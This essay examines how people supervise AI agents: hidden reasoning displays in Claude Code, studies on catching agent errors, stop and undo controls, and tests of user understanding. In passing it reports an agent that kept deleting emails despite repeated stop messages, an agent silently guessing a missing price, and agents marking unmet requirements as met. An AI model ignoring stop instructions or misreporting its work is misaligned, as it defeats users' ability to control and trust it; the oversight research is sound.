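Coding agents are simplifying their displays too. Claude Code showed the name of each file as it read it until early 2026, when Anthropic collapsed those lines. A Hacker News thread titled *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* got 574 points on its first day.

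Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, said that Claude now ran longer and used more tools than a year earlier, and that the product had to adapt. He wanted "great defaults for the majority" and plenty of customisation for everyone else. Users could see full file paths in verbose mode, a more detailed display.

Many developers didn't accept this. One of them, steinnes, had often used the file names to tell when Claude needed "a little more context", and had saved thousands of tokens by interrupting early. Others found the output of verbose mode far too long. One developer, who uses a screen reader, objected that the choice was now between no information and all of it. This was a problem for them because a listener can't skim past the parts that don't matter.

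The developers had the better argument, because a file name takes little space and the user often knows something about the file that the agent doesn't. Some shortening is still reasonable, since longer runs produce more lines. The consumer equivalent of a file name is the name of a person, company or document. If the agent shows "Reading 4 emails from the Hotel Miramar" instead of "Reading 4 emails", the family can notice that they stayed at the Hotel Mirador.

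Anthropic also stopped showing Claude Code's reasoning by default. In another post, bcherny said that most people didn't look at it, that hiding it didn't change the reasoning itself, and that skipping the summaries made the program faster. Users could turn the summaries back on. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where some developers said they felt pushed out of the programming process. They lost a useful safeguard only if people catch more mistakes when they can see the reasoning.

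### Whether people catch more mistakes

Better displays make an agent's work easier to follow. In *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025), people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, from interactive diagrams than from raw text. Participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found raw reasoning harder to interpret and more tiring than summaries or explanations written afterwards. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people who had used coding agents answered questions about ten recorded runs. They located errors faster and more accurately with a visual record than with the agent's ordinary display.

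Users find it easier to locate an error than to notice that there is one. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a technology company ask Magentic-UI how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find it, and only half of those users noticed.

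In the second study, people recognised that the agent's answer was wrong 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a cited summary, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The displays were tested on different questions, so these differences are only suggestive, but people's explanations are consistent with them. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable.

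For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record and tested this display on twelve new people. The share of correct judgements rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, which could easily be chance. When people found an error, they took 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers suspect that this confidence came from the green ticks beside each requirement, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met the requirement.

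*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check finished work when nothing looks wrong. Its co-authors include Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in the 1997 debates. The study gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

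The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A visible failure made them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

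The most useful thing for a consumer agent to show is probably a short list of what it assumed, because a tidy account of twelve sensible steps gives users a reason not to check the result. A note such as "I couldn't find the child's price, so I used half the adult price" shows them where to look.

### The Interactive Reasoning study

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, which lets users change a model's reasoning before it gives its final answer. Hippo turns the reasoning into a branching tree of topics, and users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any part. It also pauses to prompt users for information that only they have, such as their budget for a trip.

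Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plainer version that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. They asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but refuse help. Afterwards they rated each version from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
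| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Understanding of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Clear layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Only just |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |
| Would use in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | No |

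Participants felt more in control with Hippo than with plain text, although they could edit the reasoning in both. One participant said that with plain text, they knew they could edit but didn't know where to start. Even in Hippo, participants rarely changed anything unless it prompted them with a question.

The study didn't measure whether participants made better decisions, which would have been hard because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. Someone could delete the branch about their parents' risk of being defrauded, get advice that suits them better, and feel more in control while making a worse choice. After using Hippo, seven participants said they read the final answer more cautiously and another seven said less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer to reflect their feedback.

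Consumer agents could ask users these questions without showing them the tree. Eleven of the 16 participants rarely or never read a model's reasoning in everyday use, so most people would probably ignore a diagram of it. They can still answer a question like "Would you take €420 now, or hold out for €600?"

### What experienced users do

Even if people are poor at checking an agent's work, they may improve with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most evidence on how people's habits change. It covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

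People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Other research on software work fits this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1 per cent of the practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also supervised their agents in ways that counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure, by revising plans with them and configuring them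 in advance to prevent particular mistakes.

The Decoder was less impressed, pointing out that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They may even supervise less closely despite interrupting a larger share of turns, if their turns contain more actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner's turn contains five actions and an expert's contains twelve. At Anthropic's rates, the beginner would interrupt once every 100 actions and the expert once every 133.

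People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than careful supervision. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because people already had what they needed. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't read the underlying conversations to check them.

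The experienced group is also unusual. Its members signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Their later sessions also ran on newer models, which may have needed less watching. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Willison about reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refusing when the product was new.

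Experienced users almost certainly check a smaller share of actions than new users. Many of them probably mean to check the actions that matter, but there is little evidence that they pick the right ones. In the study of hidden defects, people who often used agents caught no more defects than people who didn't. Programming skill did make a difference, with beginners catching 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to measure what share of Claude's harmful actions new and experienced users stop.

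People using consumer agents are usually doing something else, so they can't be relied on to learn to interrupt well, and the agent's own pauses matter more. In Anthropic's data, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is encouraging, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

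### Stopping and correcting

Stopping an agent prevents its next action. If the user presses Stop while the model is still writing, that action hasn't started, but if a tool is already running, an email may be on its way. The app should therefore report which actions were completed, for example: "Stopped. The email to the hotel was already sent, but the email to the airline was not."

A stop button has to act on the software that runs the agent's tools, because a model has to interpret a typed "stop" and may not follow it. Summer Yue typed three messages telling OpenClaw to stop, and it kept deleting emails. Software that blocks further tool calls works regardless of how the model responds. The button should also halt any helper agents and scheduled tasks, or the work may resume later.

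Correcting an agent is more complicated, because a mistake can affect both the information the agent is working from (its context) and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the two. Software can always return the context to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions in the outside world.

Returning an agent to an earlier point can erase its record of actions it has already taken. Suppose the agent picks the wrong hotel booking, emails the hotel about it, and then goes back to the moment before it chose. Its context no longer contains the mistaken assumption or any trace of the email, so it may send a second message that contradicts the first without explaining why. The software should keep a separate list of completed actions and put it back into the context after every correction.

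### Undoing a file edit, an email and a payment

Few researchers have worked on undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information over time and found only 27 with any rollback method. Methods for reversing effects outside the agent, such as payments, were even rarer.

| | Before it takes effect | Soon afterwards | Later | What nobody can undo |
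| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File edit | Discard the change | Restore the saved copy | Reverse only the agent's changes | What people did after reading the wrong version |
| Email | Delete the draft | Cancel it, if the app is still holding it | Send a correction | The recipient having read it |
| Payment | Cancel it | Ask the shop to cancel the order | Seek a refund or dispute the charge | Fees and missed bills in the meantime |

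File edits are the easiest agent actions to undo. The agent saves a copy of the file, makes the change, and restores the copy if the user asks. But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring the copy can erase a colleague's later work. The software should first check whether the file has changed since the agent last edited it. If it has, the software should reverse only the agent's edits and show the user any that overlap with the colleague's.

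An email can't be undone once it has reached the recipient's mailbox. Deleting it from the Sent folder doesn't affect that copy. The agent can only draft a correction, which should state what was wrong: "Please ignore our earlier message accepting €420. We have not agreed to a partial refund." The hotel may still argue that the family accepted.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment method and the seller. A shop can often cancel a card payment before it collects the money. After that, the buyer needs a refund or has to dispute the charge with the card company. Getting a bank transfer back usually requires the recipient's cooperation. EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not a hotel room or flight for a particular date, so travel bookings made by an AI agent are among the hardest purchases to reverse. Even a full refund can arrive a week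 later, after a rent payment has failed for lack of money.

Computer scientists call a refund or a correction "compensation" because it offsets an action without erasing it. An undo button should make that difference clear. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a dialog that previews which steps the software can restore and marks those it can't. For the holiday agent, the dialog might read: "Undo today's work? I can restore 12 newsletters and delete 2 drafts. I can't take back the email to the hotel, but I can draft a correction."

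Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 60 actions a day would take an irreversible one about every two days. The share is probably higher for consumer agents, because nearly half of the sampled actions were software work and sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

### What a delay buys

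Delaying an irreversible action gives the user time to cancel it. Gmail can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for someone who has just written it to remember a missing attachment. An agent's user often hasn't seen the message, so they need more time.

The earlier test for approval requests also applies here, except that *k* is now the chance that the user looks in time and notices the mistake. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's emails contain a mistake that would cost $50. If half of users look within ten minutes and 80 per cent of those spot the mistake, a ten-minute delay saves an average of 40 cents per email, which is probably worth the wait. The delay saves almost nothing at three in the morning, when almost nobody looks.

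A delay therefore suits daytime emails of moderate importance, where a late reply does little harm. Overnight, the agent should hold the message until the user has had a chance to see it. Payments and permanent deletions still need explicit approval.

The agent should also check the mailbox again just before sending, since the hotel may have written during the waiting time to offer the full €600.

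## Testing whether users understand the agent and can direct it

A stop button, an undo list or a ten-minute delay helps only people who know it exists and what it does. Companies often ask users whether they like and trust a product, but the answers don't show whether those users could stop an agent that was emailing the wrong hotel. Questions with right and wrong answers give a better indication of whether they could.

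### Five questions with checkable answers

Someone understands a consumer agent well enough to direct it if they can answer five questions about their own account.

| Question | Where to find the right answer | A plausible wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can it reach? | Connected apps, saved passwords, open sign-ins | "Only my email", when it is still signed in to a shop |
| What will it do without asking? | The company's rules and the user's own | "It always asks before it sends anything" |
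| What does it remember? | The list of stored memories | "Nothing, I deleted that chat" |
| When might a weaker model answer? | Usage limits and fallback rules | "Never, I pay for the best one" |
| How do I stop it? | The control that halts tools, helper agents and scheduled tasks | "I type 'stop'" |

The product team has to write the answer key before testing users. If the team can't agree on whether the agent sends routine emails without asking, users can't be expected to know. The answer about weaker models doesn't have to include model names. A user who knows that drafts may get worse after they reach their weekly limit can wait until the limit resets to draft a lease.

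Users who misunderstand an assistant's memory are easy to find. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that some people thought memory lasted for only one conversation. When the assistant kept following a bad instruction, they opened a new chat to clear it, which doesn't work if the product has already saved the instruction to memory.

None of the five questions is about how the agent works internally. Researchers call a person's understanding of a system a mental model. A functional model covers what the system does and how to use it, while a structural model also covers how it works. One might expect people with a structural model to supervise the system better.

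In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on using a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions. Everyone then used the assistant to write a cover letter. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

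The people who had seen the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters and handed in letters with more errors. The difference was moderate, at 0.67 standard deviations. It may not be reliable, since a pilot with eight people had found the opposite and the group that saw the shorter video included more native English speakers. The experiment gives designers no reason to expect a lesson on language models to help users catch mistakes, though it doesn't show that explanations do harm.

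### What people expect of a helper

People who haven't learned an agent's rules have to guess them from how the company presents it. Polat notes that one of Muse's designers talked about making it feel more like an entity than a tool. Users who picture a personal helper with its own computer would guess much correctly, including that it can browse shops, needs their permission to get into their accounts, and can work while they sleep.

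Comparing an agent to a human helper is misleading about some of the things that matter most. A human helper who is told on Monday not to write to the airline until the user has phoned will probably still remember on Friday, and will stop deleting emails when told to. An agent may forget the instruction or keep deleting, and its provider may switch it to a less capable model partway through the job without changing its name or voice.

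In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups.

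Nine months later, a second study with 604 people found the same effect on beliefs and also measured behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People chose the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. But when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all groups.

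One short video therefore changed people's beliefs more than their behavior. Users of a consumer agent with a face and a name get the same message every day, so the effect on them could be stronger. Experience with an agent's answers might also correct those beliefs. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta's answers rated the cognitive abilities of language models lower than those who hadn't. But Theta was wrong half the time, and users of an agent that is right 98 times out of 100 have far fewer chances to learn how it differs from a person.

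Designers can keep presenting the agent as a helper, which makes the product easier to approach. The test should focus on where the agent behaves differently from a person.

### Why satisfaction and trust don't measure understanding

*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) studied a laptop-recommendation chatbot designed to be transparent. A "Why this ranking?" button opened a chart, and another click opened a table of the penalties each laptop had received. Seven people used the chatbot for three tasks while thinking aloud.

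They rated the chatbot as easy and satisfying throughout, and six of the seven said they would use or try one like it. But the ranking explanation caused the most severe usability problem, which affected four people and was rated 3 on a severity scale where 4 is critical. One participant asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" Another expected a higher number to be good. The chatbot had also marked down a laptop for its storage, although the participant hadn't asked for any particular amount. Participants rated the task that used the explanation as the least easy, which was some sign of the problem, but their satisfaction ratings didn't reflect it.

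With so few people, four out of seven is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. Small tests are much more useful for finding problems than for estimating how many users they affect. If a problem affects 30 per cent of users, a test with seven people has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one affected user. For a problem that affects 5 per cent, the chance is only 30 per cent, so the test could easily miss a rare but expensive misunderstanding about payments.

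Users can come to trust an agent more without understanding it better. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. People had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more of a trait, but they misjudged its level for 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, honest and funny than its scores indicated, and much less serious.

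About half of the participants then saw a chart of their chatbot's predicted personality. They rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and, after chatting, reported more trust in the chatbot than the other participants did (5.60 against 5.13). But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they didn't revise their instructions more often. Karny and colleagues collected predictions only before showing the chart, so they couldn't test whether it made participants' predictions more accurate.

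The "actual" traits were scores from inside a small model, and people might have been better at predicting what the model would say than those scores. The evidence on trust is also weak, because the change in trust from before to after the chat didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Stated trust and a feeling of control are also poor guides to behaviour. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the tool video reported more trust in the output of language models than those who had watched the companion video. In the second study, the two groups followed Theta's answers about equally often. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that trust can also rise while people contribute less of what only they know. Pang and colleagues found that people valued controlling a model's reasoning, but that this control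 made only some of them more cautious about the result.

Asking users whether they understand an agent is not a reliable test of whether they do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.0 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6 per cent had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. In the study's interviews, which used a separate sample, almost half of the participants described their understanding as partial or absent. The difference between the survey and the interviews may partly reflect who took part, but it is also easier to tick "full understanding" on a form than to defend it to an interviewer.

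### A test in five parts

A better test gives people a task and compares the result with the answer key. The tester needs an agent connected to an invented mailbox, shop and bank account, so that mistakes do no harm. The agent's actions should follow a script, because otherwise one participant might get a mistake that is hard to spot and another might get none.

To test whether participants can predict the agent's next action, the tester pauses the agent at 12 points and asks them whether it will act, ask the user or refuse. If each answer is correct at four of those points, a participant who always says "it will ask" scores only 4 out of 12.

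Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, used a looser version of this with 31 people who were new to agents. Participants used Operator, an early OpenAI agent, or its rival Manus to plan holidays, make slides or budget $2,000. The interviewer occasionally asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next. Most completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and were impressed. But one of the five main difficulties the study found was that the agents' abilities didn't match what people had pictured.

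Correct predictions are strong evidence of understanding, although some people get them right for the wrong reason. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that participants whose mental model fully matched the algorithm predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5 per cent of the time. However, 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more with a mental model that matched poorly or not at all. The test cases should therefore distinguish between the theories users are likely to hold. For example, if the agent asks only before sending sensitive emails, the test needs to include a thank-you note as well as a complaint. Otherwise, people who believe it asks before every email will get full marks.

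**Finding a planted mistake.** The participant reviews the results of ten finished tasks, some of which are wrong. In one, the agent has accepted €420 from the hotel because it read the terms for a different room. Someone who rejects everything will catch every mistake, so the score should be the share of wrong results they reject minus the share of correct results they reject. A user who rejects 70 per cent of the wrong results and 20 per cent of the correct ones scores 50. One who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong results and 60 per cent of the correct ones scores only 20.

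The tester should look at what people approve rather than ask whether they noticed mistakes. Everyone in Rismani and colleagues' experiment noticed that the assistant made errors, but accepted suggestions still added errors to the letters.

**Change a standing rule.** The tester asks the participant to let the agent answer the hotel's questions about dates, but never about money. The hotel then sends one email about dates and one about money. If the agent answers the one about money, the tester has to check whether the participant set the wrong rule or the agent ignored the right one, because only setting the wrong rule is a failure of understanding.

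The same rule needs another test after compaction, which a short session won't trigger on its own. If compaction starts when a 200,000-token context is 90 per cent full, the conversation must first reach 180,000 tokens. A tester can load a long history in advance or lower the token count that triggers compaction.

One task tests whether participants can recover from an agent's wrong actions. The agent emails the wrong hotel and archives 40 messages, including an unpaid bill. The participant has to stop the agent, list what it has already done, restore the bill and identify what can't be undone. The tester records how long this takes and how much the participant leaves unrepaired.

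*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) offers some useful measures for such tests, including the number of problems participants detected and fixed. Participants also explained what the agent did and why, and the researchers scored depth of understanding by counting the separate points in each explanation. Because this method favors talkative people, it would be safer to check each point against the agent's record and count only the correct ones.

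Participants use the agent for their own tasks for two weeks, then repeat the first four parts of the test with new cases. The first session mostly measures what the introduction taught them. By the second, they have formed habits, approved sign-ins they may have forgotten, and told the agent things it has stored. These differ from person to person, so the tester needs a new answer key for each participant. Some participants should take only the second test, because the first one teaches people what to look for.

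### Whether people noticed a notice

Testers should check separately whether users notice the agent's messages, since a user can't act on a message about a weaker model if they never saw it. Testers can ask people afterwards whether they remember the message, and compare their answers with those of a control group. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) show why this comparison is needed in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

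In one experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds saying they would be talking to an AI, then a banner throughout the chat. A third group saw the same kind of label along with the chatbot's instructions, including its goal of changing their opinion and an order not to reveal that goal.

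Afterwards, 97.8 per cent of the group with the plain AI label remembered seeing one. So did 29.5 per cent of the control group, who hadn't seen any label. Some of the correct answers in the labelled group must therefore have been guesses too. Suppose that a share *r* of that group really remembered the label, and that the others said yes as often as the control group did. Then

*0.978 = r + (1 − r) · 0.295*

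*r = (0.978 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) ≈ 0.97*

so about 97 per cent really remembered it. Simply subtracting one figure from the other would give 68 per cent, which is too low, because many people who would have guessed yes also remembered the label.

The correction hardly changes this result because almost everyone said yes, but it would matter much more if fewer people had. If 50 per cent of an agent's users said they had seen a fallback notice, and 29.5 per cent of people who never got one said the same, only about 29 per cent of users would actually have noticed it. A small label in a busy chat is more likely to produce such a low figure than a card that blocks the screen for ten seconds.

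A notice may have no effect even if everyone remembers it. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the plain AI label, probably because 98 per cent of the control group already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's goal and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points, although fewer people (79.1 per cent) remembered that disclosure.

The same reasoning probably applies to agents, although the experiment was about political persuasion. A label such as "Your agent uses AI and can make mistakes" repeats what users know, but "A simpler model wrote this draft" may give them new information. Researchers can test the second label by measuring whether people who see it check the draft more carefully than people who don't.

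### Comparing three interfaces

Many people now use agents that hide model, effort or context settings, but no published experiment appears to have hidden these settings from some users, shown them to others and compared what the two groups understood.

The closest studies are mostly about chatbots. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had 365 people choose between a large model and a small, energy-efficient one. Telling people about energy use multiplied their odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. Those who chose it wrote prompts similar to the others' but were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. Because people picked their own model, the two groups may also have differed from the start. But if a model's label affects how good its answers seem, satisfaction is an especially bad way to compare an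 interface that shows the model with one that hides it.

*From Perception to Action* (2026) also concerns energy, and examines additions to a chat interface such as an energy estimate with each reply and a mode users can select. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants kept a diary of which models they used, why they chose them and how satisfied they were, but the questionnaire didn't check whether their beliefs about the models were right. Shome and colleagues' study of Operator and Manus comes closer to comparing agents, since Operator had a minimal chat and Manus showed a detailed log of its actions. But the two products also had different abilities, and the study didn't set out to isolate the effect of the display.

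Any company that runs an agent could do a fairly simple experiment to test whether users understand the agent and can direct it. The company could give the same agent three different interfaces but keep the approval requests, activity records and stop buttons identical.

| | Simple | Layered | Full control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice when a weaker one takes over | Menu |
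| Effort | Automatic | Automatic, with "Think this over again" on drafts | Setting for each task |
| Context | Automatic | Automatic, with a list of the rules it is keeping | Meter, manual compaction and an editable list of rules |

The company should use a short quiz to sort people into novices and experts, then randomly assign the members of each group to the three interfaces. Otherwise, opposite effects on the two groups can cancel out. Suppose novices catch 50 per cent of planted mistakes with the simple interface and 30 per cent with full control, while experts catch 50 and 70 per cent. With equal numbers of novices and experts, both interfaces average 50 per cent, and the company would wrongly conclude that the choice of interface doesn't matter.

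*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of AI agents in software engineering, gives some reason to expect such a split. It found that people who thought they knew less than the agent treated it as an expert partner, while those who thought they knew more used it as a tool or, at best, a junior colleague. People who see an agent as the expert may be slower to question it, whatever controls they have.

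The experiment would need about 490 people, far more than seven. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 80 per cent requires about 82 people per group, and three interfaces and two levels of experience make six groups. The experiment would also need replacements for people who drop out before the second session, but the total would still be small for a company with millions of users.

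If the case for simple interfaces is right, novices should do at least as well with the simple version as with the others, including after two weeks. The layered version would be the best option if it let experts get more from the agent without making novices worse at predicting what it will do.

### Results that should change the design

The team should decide before the test how large a failure it will accept, with a stricter limit for payments than for newsletters. These results call for a change:

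- **Restore a control** if people with the layered or full version get clearly better results on work that matters to them, and people with the simple version can't match them by asking for more care.
- **Restore a control** if people recognise a poor result or a broken rule but can't find a way to correct it.
- **Add a notice** if people don't realise that a weaker model has taken over, and those who are told would wait, recheck the work or ask for another attempt.
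- **Add a notice** if people know at first what the agent can reach or remember but get it wrong after two weeks. It should appear when the agent is about to use that access or memory.
- **Narrow what the agent may do** if people expect it to ask before an action that it takes alone, and they can't easily undo that action.
- **Narrow what the agent may do** if people keep approving planted mistakes in payments, deletions or messages to others after the team has improved the approval card. The agent can prepare the booking and leave the last click to the user.
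- **Narrow what the agent may do** if people can't stop it before it does more damage. Until they can, it shouldn't take irreversible actions while they are away.
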